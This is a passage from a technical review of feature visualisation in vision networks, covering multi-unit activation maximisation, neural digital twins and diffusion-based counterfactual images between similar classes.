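$$(1-\gamma)\nabla a_i + (1+\gamma)\nabla a_j$$

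so the search gives more weight to the unit that lags behind. At $\gamma = 1$ the stronger unit drops out of the gradient, and the objective equals twice the smaller activation. A weakness of the penalty is that it compares raw activations. If photographs of candles typically give a logit of 15 and photographs of peppers typically give 30, then forcing the two logits to be equal will probably produce an unconvincing pepper.

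The results depend on which two classes are combined. Many of the examples involve the brambling, a small finch. Sometimes the image takes its shape from one class and its colour from the other. "Goldfish" with "brambling" gives a red brambling, and "spider monkey" with "brambling" gives a yellow spider monkey. Adding "gazelle" gives the bird horns, and adding "scuba diver" puts it underwater. In other images both objects keep their own form within one scene, so the brambling sits on a dining table or appears as a print on an apron.

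The "candles" pairs are more informative about the network. An ordinary search for the candle unit tends to end at the same kind of image wherever it starts. Adding a second unit changes which image maximises the objective, so the search ends at a different image that still activates the candle unit, and different partners can reveal different things the unit responds to. In the piano image, it responds to something people would call a candle. The castle image looks more like a building on fire, which suggests that flames or a warm glow can activate the unit without any candle. The "American lobster" image shows people eating a lobster from a plate, and the "prison" image shows a prison from outside at night. Dinner tables and lights in the dark are plausible settings for candles in ImageNet photographs, and a search for the candle unit alone might never have shown them.

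It isn't always clear which unit's facet the image shows. The night scene may reflect the prison unit as much as the candle unit, and Nguyen and colleagues claim only that a pair can reveal a new facet of one or the other. The image is also a compromise between two activations, so some of its contents may contribute little to the candle unit's activation. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that the castle and piano images both activate "candles" strongly, but they give no values. A useful check would be to compare those activations with those from ordinary photographs of candles, then paint out the flames on the castle and see how much the activation falls.

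### Adding and interpolating hidden units

Hidden units often respond to a texture, a colour or a part of an object, so their combinations can be simpler than those of whole classes. In *Feature Visualization*, one unit responds to black-and-white pictures and another to mosaics, and raising both produces a black-and-white mosaic. Olah and colleagues compare this to Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The mosaic example probably works so well because colour and pattern are separate properties, and one surface can have both. Two units that respond to different shapes in the same place may be harder to combine.

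Olah and colleagues also made series of images that change gradually from one unit's preferred pattern to another's. Each image maximises

$$(1-t)\,a_i(x) + t\,a_j(x)$$

with $t$ rising from 0 to 1 along the series. If the search optimised each image separately, similar objects could end up in different places and the series would jump about. To prevent this, they added a small alignment term that rewards the images for having similar activations in lower layers. They also built the images partly from shared components, which makes it easier for objects to line up. Both measures make the series look smoother, so a gradual change from one picture to the next is weak evidence that the network itself represents a continuous range between the two features.

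DeepDream, a technique for making surreal pictures, activates all the units in a layer together by maximising the sum of their squared activations. The gradient of a square is proportional to the activation itself, so the search gives the most weight to the units that already respond most. It therefore exaggerates whatever the layer has begun to detect, but does not show how any two units interact.

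### Single units or other directions

A single unit is a special case of a direction, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all the others. Many networks set negative activations to zero unit by unit, which gives units some special status, but whether they are easier to interpret than other directions has to be tested. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues cite conflicting early evidence. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as single units, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single units interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' own experience, random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than units. They don't give the rates, and they chose the random directions in their illustrations because they looked interpretable. They also say they have almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful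 ones exist.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) shows that a single unit can be ambiguous. It examines CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on a dataset of simple shapes. One hidden unit responds strongly to both circles and squares, but only weakly to a triangle alone. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so features share units. An image optimised to activate both this unit and a "red" unit could therefore show either a red circle or a red square.

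Targeting a group of units makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) does this to help explain a classifier's predictions in words. It identifies hidden units that contributed to a prediction, then uses MACO to maximise the plain sum of their activations. These units all contributed to the same prediction, so they can presumably be active together, and activating one is less likely to prevent the others from activating than it would be with an arbitrary pair of units. A few units with large activations could still account for most of the sum.

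### Testing which combinations are possible

Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, use joint activation to test which pairs of features a network can represent at the same time. They begin with a picture of a "broccoli elephant" made by the image generator DALL-E 3. People can see both the broccoli and the elephant in it, although they have probably never seen the two combined. Two features that never occur together in photographs may therefore still be compatible in a visual system. Other pairs may be incompatible because of how the system computes them. For example, if one unit computed $x$ and another computed $-x$, no image could raise both.

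For two units with activations $y = (y_1, y_2)$, Hamblin and colleagues describe a combination by an angle $\theta$. At 0 degrees only the first unit is active, at 90 degrees only the second, and at 45 degrees both are equally active. The angle 315 degrees means that the first unit is high and the second equally far below zero, which corresponds to an unweighted difference. They then maximise

$$C(y,\theta;p) = \frac{(y\cdot h)^{p+1}}{(\lVert y\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert)^{p}}, \qquad h = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

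an objective that earlier work on feature visualisation had already used. Because $h$ has length 1, the formula is simply the dot product of $y$ and $h$ multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, raised to the power $p$. The dot product grows with the activations. The cosine, also called the cosine similarity, reaches 1 only when the activations are in the target proportion. They set $p = 4$.

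The table shows how this works for a target of 45 degrees, using four invented pairs of activations, scaled so that each unit's maximum is 1.

| Activations | Cosine similarity | Dot product | Combined objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.05, 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The dot product is proportional to the sum of the activations here, and it is highest for the unequal pair in the second row. It is also the same for an image that fully activates one unit and not the other as for an image that activates both halfway. Cosine similarity alone would be high for the last row, even though both units are almost inactive. The combined objective is highest for the third row, where the activations are balanced and reasonably strong.

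Hamblin and colleagues tested hidden units of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They measured activations on a sample of ImageNet photographs and selected pairs from the same layer whose correlation was the highest, the lowest or the closest to zero. Because units have different ranges, they first optimised an image for each unit alone and used the activation it reached to set that unit's scale. They then ran 300 searches per pair, using 5 random seeds for each of 60 target angles spaced 6 degrees apart. All the searches used gradient ascent, with additional techniques from Fel and colleagues to improve the images.

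### How to read a combination plot

Hamblin and colleagues display each pair in what they call a feature combination plot. It has one axis for each unit, and the tip of each axis marks the highest activation the unit reached when they optimised it alone. A grey cloud of points shows the activations that photographs produce. For each target angle, another point shows the activations from the best of the five attempts. At every second angle, the synthesised image appears just beyond that point.

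A red loop shows the average score of the five attempts at each angle. The search usually succeeded at angles where the loop lies far from the centre and usually failed where it dips towards the centre. The loop measures the objective, which has a different scale from the activations on the axes, so only its shape and orientation matter. Images in the upper-right quarter of the plot raise both units' activations. In the lower-right quarter, the first unit's activation is above zero and the second's is below, as in contrastive activation maximisation.

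One plot shows the most negatively correlated pair of units in an early layer, conv2d2. The two units respond to gratings with opposite orientations, and photographs rarely activate both. The red loop collapses in the upper-right quarter but looks similar in the other three, so the search also had great difficulty activating the units together. A crosshatch contains gratings of both orientations, so the preferred patterns don't obviously exclude each other. The difficulty more likely comes from how the network computes the two units. For example, each orientation might inhibit the unit that responds to the other.

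Hamblin and colleagues note that the next operation in the network sets negative activations to zero, so the blocked quarter is the only one in which both activations would reach later layers. They suggest that the network learned to prevent this combination because it would have increased the training loss. This is a guess based on the shape of the plot, and testing it would require examining the weights that feed the two units.

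For other negatively correlated pairs, the search finds images that activate both units, even though photographs rarely do. The gap in the grey cloud for these pairs arises because the collection contains few photographs with both features, not because of a limit of the network. These pairs could not have been distinguished from the gratings by their correlations alone.

Two pairs of units with zero correlation on photographs also behaved differently from each other. In one pair, raising one unit lowered the other in proportion, so at 45 degrees each could reach only about half its maximum. In the other pair, both units could approach their maxima together. The proportional trade-off helps explain why one unit so often dominates a plain sum. Under this trade-off every mixture has the same sum, so maximising the sum does not favour a balanced image. For a pair like the gratings, where mixtures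 produce even lower activations, the sum is highest when only one unit is active.

A success in this test is stronger evidence than a failure. One image that raises both units shows that the combination is possible, even if the image looks nothing like a photograph. Five failed attempts don't prove that it is impossible, because gradient ascent guarantees only a local maximum and the image prior limits which images the search can produce. It would help to use more seeds and to start some searches from the photographs that come closest to activating both units.

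Hamblin and colleagues present this as a first look at a few pairs in one network, and they invite others to suggest more. There appears to be no direct follow-up. It is unclear how common impossible pairs are, or whether they also occur in vision transformers. The experiments covered only hidden units, so it is also unclear how far two class logits can vary independently.

### Driving one recorded neuron and quieting the others

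An image that activates one neuron without activating others would let neuroscientists control part of a living brain without touching it. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so the search for such an image has to use a model. Researchers show an animal many images, record its neurons, and train an artificial network to predict each neuron's response. They then optimise an image for the predicted response and can show the result to the animal. *Most discriminative stimuli for functional cell type clustering*, a 2024 study by Burg, Zenkel and colleagues, calls such a model a digital twin.

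The best-known experiment is by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*. They used an artificial network to synthesise images for chosen recording sites in V4, an intermediate area of the monkey visual cortex. The images pushed activity at the targeted sites above naturally occurring levels when shown to the animals. Bashivan and colleagues also attempted the harder task of activating one site while suppressing all the other recorded sites. They describe the independent control they achieved as unprecedented, although "not yet perfect".

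Burg and colleagues are more pessimistic about images that isolate a single neuron. They argue that this is often impossible in practice, because a recording usually includes several neurons of the same functional type, which respond to the same things. Some geometry shows how much selectivity can cost. Suppose a digital twin predicts each neuron's response as a weighted sum of features that all the neurons share, and that the feature vector has a fixed length. If $\varphi$ is the angle between two neurons' weight vectors, the highest response of the first neuron with the second held at zero is a fraction

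$$\sin\varphi$$

of its unrestricted maximum. At 60 degrees the first neuron can still reach 87 per cent of its maximum. At 30 degrees it can reach 50 per cent, and at 10 degrees only 17 per cent. Holding more neurons at zero rules out more directions and can lower the maximum further. This calculation ignores the limits on which features a real image can produce, but it shows why a failure to isolate a neuron may have little to do with the quality of the search.

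The same geometry applies to two logits in an ordinary classifier, so isolating one of two classes with similar weights is just as costly.

### Selecting a type of neuron

Burg and colleagues target a group of similar neurons instead of a single neuron. Because the groups aren't known in advance, their method finds the groups and the images together.

1. Assign the neurons at random to a small number of clusters.
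2. For each cluster, synthesise a stimulus that raises the average response of its neurons and suppresses the average responses of the other clusters.
3. Move each neuron to the cluster whose stimulus drives it most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neuron moves.
5. Try splitting each cluster, and keep the split if it improves the average objective.

For cluster $c$ out of $K$, the objective is

$$J_c = \log\frac{\exp(\bar r_c/\tau)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(\bar r_k/\tau)}$$

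where $\bar r_k$ is the average response of cluster $k$. Apart from the constant $\log K$, this is log-softmax applied to clusters instead of classes. The temperature $\tau$, a positive number, controls how the objective treats rivals. A very small $\tau$ makes it depend almost entirely on the strongest cluster, while a very large one makes it compare the target with the average of all the clusters. Burg and colleagues used 1.6, the best value within a broad range of good ones. The factor $1/K$ helps when the number of clusters changes, because $J_c$ is then zero whenever all the clusters respond equally, however many there are.

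Burg and colleagues' main test used a digital twin of 2,448 mouse retinal ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. A classifier had already sorted these cells into 17 known functional types. The synthesised stimuli were 50-frame videos of 18 by 16 pixels, in green and ultraviolet light. The search started from noise and took ten gradient steps. They optimised the videos on 80 per cent of the cells and tested them on the rest. They report that the method recovered functional clusters, but warn that the classifier's labels are an imperfect reference. They also applied the method to 167 ganglion cells from a marmoset and 1,030 V4 neurons from macaques.

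Using simulated responses with simulated noise, they estimate that these stimuli could identify a cell's type 20 per cent faster than traditional methods. They also judged selectivity on the mouse cells from responses predicted by the digital twin, whereas Bashivan and colleagues recorded activity from living animals.

Suppressing other neurons also means something different in the two studies. Each visual neuron responds to a limited part of the visual field, called its receptive field. Burg and colleagues compare cell types by using a digital twin to centre the same stimulus on each neuron's receptive field in turn. In an experiment, a single picture on a screen falls differently on each receptive field, so a stimulus that separates two cell types in the model may not quiet every neuron of the other type at once.

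A more basic limit is that distinct types may not exist in every part of the brain. *Learning to cluster neuronal function* (2025) tests this by training digital twins with an added term that encourages neurons to form clusters. If clear types existed, the term should have improved the predictions or made the clusters more consistent. The results suggest that excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex form a functional continuum. Neurons just either side of a boundary in a continuum respond almost alike, so no image can cleanly drive one side while suppressing the other. The retina is a more favourable case because biologists know many types there from other evidence.

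### Selecting brain regions and network layers

Studies of people usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) describes images synthesised from the predicted responses of individual voxels. The images for voxels in face-selective regions contain eyes and mouths, while those for scene-selective regions contain things like buildings, streets and receding ground. Images for some voxels outside the established regions show scenes or upright bodies, which suggests where to look for further selective areas.

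*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* applies a similar approach to the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. The target is a weighted sum of units in EmoNet, a network that classifies the emotional content of images, with weights that predict the activity of amygdala voxels. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies and selects codes for a generator network, which requires no gradient. The study produced separate images for the whole amygdala, four of its subregions and two visual areas. However, an image optimised for one region will also raise the predicted response of any region with similar weights. Subtracting the other region's prediction from the target would make the image more selective, but would also weaken the predicted response of the intended region by an amount that depends on the angle between the two sets of weights.

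In *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) synthesised a set of 16 images to distinguish between whole layers of a network. With natural photographs, neighbouring layers of InceptionV1 tend to respond similarly to the same pairs of images, so a brain region that resembles one layer also resembles the next. Peng and colleagues first optimised noise for 28,800 steps to activate learned channels, which produced colourful, distinct pictures. For each of 12 layers, they then calculated a table of how similarly the layer responded to every pair of images. Finally, they optimised all 16 images together for another 1,800 steps to reduce the sum of the squared correlations between the layers' tables.

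Thirty people viewed the images during fMRI. Most layers matched limited regions of the cortex, and these regions overlapped less than those found with natural photographs. This selectivity is a property of the whole set of images, since no single image has to activate one layer and suppress another. Peng and colleagues also obtained comparable results with existing photographs by statistically removing whatever the other 11 layers could explain before matching a layer to a brain region.

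### What makes a rival go quiet

A neuron can fall silent because its preferred features are missing, or because the image contains something that inhibits it. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Franke and colleagues that many neurons in the visual cortex have a raised baseline firing rate, which increases in response to preferred features and drops in response to certain others. To describe both ends of this range in monkey neurons, the paper runs 1.2 million existing ImageNet photographs through a digital twin that predicts each neuron's response, then selects the photographs with the highest and lowest predictions. It first equalises the strength of the images within the neuron's receptive field, so that differences in contrast alone can't determine the ranking.

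Artificial units can behave in the same way, since a negative weight lets one feature lower a unit that another feature raises. A search that raises one unit and lowers a rival may therefore add a feature that inhibits the rival, even if that feature contributes nothing to the target. A viewer could easily mistake the added feature for part of what the target unit detects. One way to check is to synthesise a second image that only lowers the rival. If the feature also appears there, and removing it from the original image leaves the target's activation unchanged, it was probably added to suppress the rival.

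## Synthesising the difference between two similar classes

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues discuss maximising the "impala" unit while minimising the "hartebeest" unit in only two sentences, and they show no image. There appears to be no published image made with that objective for these two antelopes or any other pair of confusable ImageNet classes. The nearest evidence comes from images synthesised separately for each class, and from a larger body of work on turning a photograph of one class into another.

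### Impala and hartebeest images made separately

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues examined the DGN-AM images for all of CaffeNet's output units and found many pairs that they could hardly tell apart, including hartebeest and impala, and baboon and macaque. To check whether their method was at fault, they took four pairs of similar classes and compared the synthesised images with the four training photographs that activated each unit most. The photographs of the two classes were as alike as the synthesised images. Any visible differences appeared in both kinds of image. Impalas had longer horns and yellower skin than hartebeests, and bullfrogs often had darker, rougher skin than tree frogs. Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable in both.

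A separate search for each class can reproduce a visible difference between them. But each search rewarded anything that raised its own logit, so the images don't show that CaffeNet uses horn length or skin colour to choose between the two antelopes. Each image also has only one activation score beneath it, so a reader can't tell how strongly an impala image activates the hartebeest unit.

Nguyen and colleagues then tried maximising softmax probabilities, so that similar classes would have to produce different images. If the African elephant is by far the strongest rival, maximising the Indian elephant's probability is nearly the same as maximising the difference between the two logits, so this is close to a direct test of the proposal. They report that the two elephants produced distinctive patterns that they could not yet fully interpret, but they did not publish the images. The patterns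 may have reflected real differences between the elephants or just texture that happened to separate the two logits.

Two of their other experiments used pairs of classes with a known difference. In one, they split five ImageNet classes, including the hartebeest, into canonical views, such as a whole animal in a typical pose, and other views. Only 6 per cent of the hartebeest photographs were canonical. A network trained on the split classes produced a whole school bus and a standing Irish terrier for the canonical units, while images for the other units looked more like fragments and texture. In the second experiment, they trained networks on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered copies, made by swapping the colour channels, shuffling the quarters of the picture, or blurring the details. The synthesised images for the altered classes showed the alteration. These results are encouraging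 for separate searches, but the differences between the paired classes were far larger than those between two antelope classes.

### Three pictures for one pair

For any two classes A and B, a researcher can synthesise an image for A alone, for A minus B, and for B minus A. Only one of the two differences may give a selective image. In the invented antelope classifier, impala minus hartebeest gives a pair of horns that the network classifies as a gazelle, while hartebeest minus impala gives only a long face, which the network classifies as a hartebeest with 79 per cent probability.

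The image for A alone is the most likely to look like the animal, but it can't show which of its features matter for the choice between A and B. The image for A minus B contains fewer features and exaggerates them, so it doesn't show how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

Two classes can also differ because one lacks a feature that the other has. If a network separates lions from tigers only by the tiger's stripes, the image for tiger minus lion would be full of stripes. For lion minus tiger, any image without stripes would do equally well, so the result would depend on the starting noise and the prior. It is useful to make both images, because a viewer who saw only the second might conclude that the network had not learned to tell the classes apart.

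The margin also grows by the same amount whether a feature adds 2 to the impala logit or takes 2 from the hartebeest logit. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses existing images to separate these two contributions for features found in a network's hidden layers. In comparisons of the beagle with other classes, it finds several features that raise the beagle logit while barely raising the rival's, or even lowering it slightly. The two contributions would be easy to separate for a synthesised image too, since the program already computes both logits. However, adding the same function of the image to every logit would change the two contributions without changing the margin or any prediction, so the split is less reliable than the margin.

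Swapping the two classes adds no information to a heatmap. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) repeats Wang and Wang's experiments and finds that when each of the two most probable classes is contrasted with its strongest rival, the two heatmaps are inverses of each other. They must be, because both describe the same photograph and swapping the classes only changes the sign. The heatmap method *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also explains a difference of logits, so it has the same symmetry for a pair. Two searches for synthesised images that start from the same noise also begin in exactly opposite directions, but they then move to different images, where the gradients differ, so each final picture can contain something the other lacks.

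Other studies look for the difference inside the network instead of optimising an image for the difference between two logits. *Summit* (2019) finds that black bears and brown bears share many channels in the middle of a network but have separate detectors for black and brown fur later on. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) compares malamutes with huskies.

### Starting from a photograph

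Starting from a real photograph solves some of these problems. A visual counterfactual changes a photograph of a hartebeest as little as possible until the classifier labels it "impala". The body stays in the picture even though it doesn't affect the margin, and a viewer can compare the result with the original. The comparison also shows which features were removed, such as the stripes when a tiger is changed into a lion.

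In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) require that the classifier assign a counterfactual to the target class, and that the counterfactual look realistic and differ minimally from the original image. Realism is the hard requirement, because changing the pixels along the classifier's gradient usually produces an adversarial example. Most recent methods therefore use a diffusion model as the image prior.

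The usual objective is the logarithm of the target class's probability. Since the original class normally has nearly all of the probability at the start, maximising this objective is close to contrastive activation maximisation that starts from a photograph instead of noise. Each counterfactual only describes a change to one photograph, though. A close-up of an animal's coat can't show whether the horns matter, so a claim about the two classes needs counterfactuals from many photographs.

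### How DiG-IN searches through a diffusion model

DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a latent, a compressed version of an image, before a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. At every step it makes two estimates of the noise, one using the text prompt and one using an empty prompt, and combines them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(C) + w\,\bigl(\epsilon(C) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

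Here $C$ is the encoded prompt, $\varnothing$ is the encoded empty prompt, and $w$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Augustin and colleagues set $w$ to 3.

They use a sampler that adds no randomness along the way. The starting noise, the prompt and the empty prompt then determine the finished image completely, and all three can serve as variables of the search:

$$\max_{z_T,\ C_1,\dots,C_T,\ \varnothing_1,\dots,\varnothing_T}\ -L\bigl(D(z_0)\bigr)$$

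In this formula $z_T$ is the starting noise, $z_0$ the final latent, $D$ the decoder and $L$ the loss, which the researcher chooses. The encoded prompts begin as text, but the search can adjust their values separately at each of the $T$ denoising steps, so they may end up corresponding to no actual words.

The gradient runs backwards from the loss through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them as needed. Neither the classifier nor Stable Diffusion needs further training.

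The diffusion model does not completely rule out adversarial changes, so Augustin and colleagues also average the classifier's loss over several random crops of the image, with a little noise added. In one example, the image is a photograph of a house finch and the target is "goldfinch". The gradient falls on the bird only when they use the crops and noise, and is otherwise scattered.

### From a photograph to a related class

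A counterfactual needs a good starting point, since the search runs for only 20 optimisation steps. DiG-IN prepares one as follows.

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in a sentence that contains its class name, for example "an image of a koala hanging on a tree".
2. The program searches for starting noise and empty-prompt values that make Stable Diffusion reproduce the photograph from this caption.
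3. While Stable Diffusion redraws the photograph, the program records which parts of the image respond to which words. The places that respond to the class name tell a segmentation model where the object is, and that model outlines it.
4. The program replaces the original class name in the caption with the target's. It reuses the recorded links between words and places so that the layout changes less.
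5. The search adjusts the starting noise, the prompt and the empty prompt to raise the target's probability while keeping the background close to the original.

The objective in the last step is

$$\log p(y \mid x) - w_1\lVert (1-S_z)\odot(z_0 - E(\hat x))\rVert^2 - w_2\lVert (1-S_x)\odot(x-\hat x)\rVert^2$$

where $y$ is the target class, $\hat x$ the photograph, $x$ the new image and $E$ the encoder that turns an image into a latent. The masks $S_x$ and $S_z$ are close to 1 on the object and close to 0 elsewhere, one for pixels and one for latents. Multiplying by $1-S$ leaves only the background, so a change there costs something while a change inside the outline is free.

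Augustin and colleagues chose this penalty because an ordinary distance between two images depends on the size of the object. Turning a large animal into another species changes many more pixels than doing the same to a small one, so no single limit suits both. However, the penalty does not keep changes to the animal itself small. If long horns were enough for the classifier to label a hartebeest an impala, the search could still change its coat and face without increasing the penalty. The picture can therefore contain differences that are not needed to change the classification.

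The published examples turn a goldfinch into a junco, a wallaby into a wombat, an orangutan into a chimpanzee and a church into a mosque. Augustin and colleagues compare them with results from DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that needs a second classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. They drew 30 examples at random from more than 3,000 and asked 30 volunteers to rate them.

| Question | DVCE | DiG-IN |
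|---|---|---|
| Is the counterfactual realistic? | 40.4% | 76.0% |
| Does it show meaningful features of the target class? | 63.7% | 81.3% |
| Does it change mainly the object? | 73.8% | 89.1% |
| Which counterfactual is better? | 18.1% | 59.5% |

In the remaining 22.5 per cent of answers to the last question, participants rated the two equal. The study left out examples in which either method failed to reach a target probability of 0.8, so it doesn't show how often DiG-IN succeeds. It also measured how good the images looked, not whether they showed what the classifier relies on. A perfect photograph of an impala would score well on every question even if changing the grass alone would have been enough to change the classifier's prediction.

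The most informative example of a confusable pair is "viaduct" and "steel arch bridge". A classifier built from CLIP gave the second label to 14 per cent of ImageNet's viaduct photographs. Augustin and colleagues took misclassified photographs and searched for versions that the classifier would label "viaduct". For one photograph, the probability of "viaduct" rose from 0.00 to 0.99. The changes suggested to them that the classifier separates the classes by the shape of the arch, which would explain why it mislabels narrow stone bridges. It would be easy to test this further by collecting photographs of stone bridges, sorting them by arch shape and checking whether the error rate varies with the shape.

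### How much of the change comes from the class name

In most DiG-IN counterfactuals between classes, the prompt changes from one class name to the other, such as from "hartebeest" to "impala", before the program uses the classifier. Stable Diffusion has learned from captioned pictures what an impala looks like, so the new prompt alone starts to change the animal into one. If the resulting animal has longer horns, they may come from Stable Diffusion's training and have nothing to do with the classifier.

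Augustin and colleagues give two reasons for not stopping after changing the class name. This step does not use the classifier, so the new image often has a low probability of belonging to the target class. The step also alters the image more than necessary. In one example, a Walker hound is turned into a redbone, another breed of hound. Changing the name preserved the layout, but the classifier gave "redbone" a probability of 0.00, which the later optimisation raised to 0.99. For a cabbage turned into a cauliflower, the optimisation raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99. In both cases, the optimisation must have added something that the classifier responds to.

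They also repeated some edits with four different classifiers and found that the choice of classifier could strongly affect the image. This is better evidence that the classifier contributes, because changing the name would have had the same effect each time. It is harder to tell where features shared by all four results come from, because the classifiers may rely on the same things, or Stable Diffusion may have supplied those features before any classifier was involved.

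A third piece of evidence comes from photographs that the classifier EVA02 had mislabelled. The target was the correct class, which the caption already named, so the program had no name to change. The optimisation still reached a high probability for that class, but the prompt had named it from the start. Most of the errors also came from wrong labels or from photographs containing several objects, so the target was sometimes already in the picture. Making an existing object more prominent is much easier than turning a hartebeest into an impala.

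The failures show how much the result depends on the name. Stable Diffusion does not associate "Clumber" with a breed of spaniel, so changing the name produced a person, and the optimisation could not turn the person into a dog. Changing "polar bear" to "American black bear" altered the layout so much that the search did not recover the original.

It would also help to publish the intermediate image, generated after the class name in the prompt is changed but before the search begins, and to give both classes' logits for all three images. If the horns appear when the name changes and the margin between the logits hardly moves, the horns probably don't matter much to the classifier. Running the search with the original name left in place would be a stricter test, though it might need more than 20 steps. Stable Diffusion would still shape the result, because the search can itself move the encoded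 prompt towards something like "impala". The picture may then acquire a whole set of impala features when only one of them affects the classifier.

### Neuron counterfactuals

DiG-IN can also edit a photograph to raise or lower the activation of a single hidden unit, which Augustin and colleagues call a neuron counterfactual. This mostly avoids the naming problem, since a hidden unit has no name to put in the prompt. They apply it to units in the layer just before the class logits to look for background features that a classifier relies on. They reverse the masks to penalise changes to the animal and let the background vary freely.

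One unit in a ResNet50 contributes to the class "fiddler crab". Raising its activation put more sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. Another unit did the same with dry grass for "prairie chicken". The probability of the class changed dramatically even though the animals barely changed. Singla and Feizi had earlier synthesised images for the same units without a diffusion model. Their images reached higher activations but showed mostly artificial patterns and usually lowered the probability of the class.

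A counterfactual that may only change the background will find a background feature if one exists, so Augustin and colleagues also checked where the activation came from. They made heatmaps for eight units and measured how much of each fell outside the animal. The share was 77 to 86 per cent for four units that Singla and Feizi had labelled as background features, and 31 to 50 per cent for four labelled as features of the animal. They point out that their penalty raises the figures for the animal units, since the search can only activate those units more by putting something in the background. The two groups still don't overlap, although eight units are a small sample.

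For each class, they also find the main patterns of variation (directions) in how the last hidden layer contributes to the logit, and change a photograph to strengthen one of them. Strengthening one pattern for "great white shark" altered the surface of the water in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator. The classifier then labelled both pictures "great white shark", though neither contained any part of a shark.

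The same method could be used for the impala and the hartebeest. At the last layer, the margin between two classes depends on a single direction, $w_i - w_j$. A search could raise or lower the activation along this direction without using either animal's name. Running the search once with the background fixed and once with the animal fixed would show whether changing the animal or changing the background moves the margin more easily.

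Augustin and colleagues also synthesised images for similar hidden units without starting from a photograph. Four units in another network all respond to water. Each responded strongly to the image made for it but not to the other three images, even though the search did not explicitly suppress the other units. Images generated from the prompt "water" alone produced much lower activations, so the optimisation found distinctions that the word did not capture. The four units were chosen as illustrations and can't show how often this happens, but suppressing a similar unit may sometimes be unnecessary when the image prior is strong.

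### Newer methods that leave out the class name

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use no text. In *FiRe*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave text-guided methods out of their comparisons because those methods rely on information from outside the classifier. Their method mixes a photograph with a fixed amount of noise and repeatedly adjusts the noisy version, while a second network predicts the clean image for the classifier. The adjustments shrink as the target's probability approaches a threshold and stop when it reaches that threshold. Stopping there helps show what separates two classes, because further changes would make a more typical impala without showing anything new about the boundary. The tests so far cover smiles and age in photographs of faces, and pacemakers in chest X-rays, but no pairs of similar species.

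The same group's next method does include them. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, edit photographs between Persian and Egyptian cats, between cougars and cheetahs, and between sorrel horses and zebras. They mix the photograph's latent with noise in proportions of 60 to 40 and remove the noise in 20 steps. At each step, the generator proposes a direction $v$ that leads to a natural image, while the classifier's gradient gives a direction $u$ that raises the target's probability. The two can conflict. When they do, CLEAR splits $u$ into a part $u_\parallel$ that runs directly against $v$ and a part $u_\perp$ at right angles to it, and weakens only the first:

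$$\hat u = u_\perp + (1-\beta)\,u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \min\left(1,\ \frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\right)$$

CLEAR halves the opposing part when the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $v$ is −0.25, and removes it when the cosine is −0.5 or below. In practice, it kept between 83 and 89 per cent of the opposing part, depending on the task. For the animal pairs, the conflict was strongest early on, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the large changes these edits require.

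They tested the parts of the method separately only on smiling faces. In that task, always removing the opposing part reduced the success rate from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent. Never weakening it barely changed the success rate but made the images less like real photographs. The classifier and the generator therefore conflict often enough to affect the image, and no setting makes the image depend on the classifier alone.

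The table gives their results for the two pairs of cats, along with those of the earlier methods they compared. RCSB confines its edits to a selected region, and *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to choose the region during editing. The success rate is the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the target class. A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better.

| Method | Persian–Egyptian: success | FID | Cougar–cheetah: success | FID |
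|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastDiME | 20.0 | 193.6 | 18.0 | 133.0 |
| DVCE | 98.5 | 46.6 | 99.0 | 46.9 |
| RCSB | 100.0 | 23.0 | 100.0 | 17.2 |
| MaskDiME | 100.0 | 36.2 | 100.0 | 37.4 |
| CLEAR | 100.0 | 26.7 | 100.0 | 21.6 |

Several methods now change the classifier's prediction every time, so the success rate no longer distinguishes them. It also doesn't show what changed in the image, since a method that turns a cougar into a complete cheetah and one that adds only the few spots the classifier needs would both score 100 per cent. Zeng and colleagues assess how realistic the images are and how closely they resemble the originals, but not which features distinguish the two cats.

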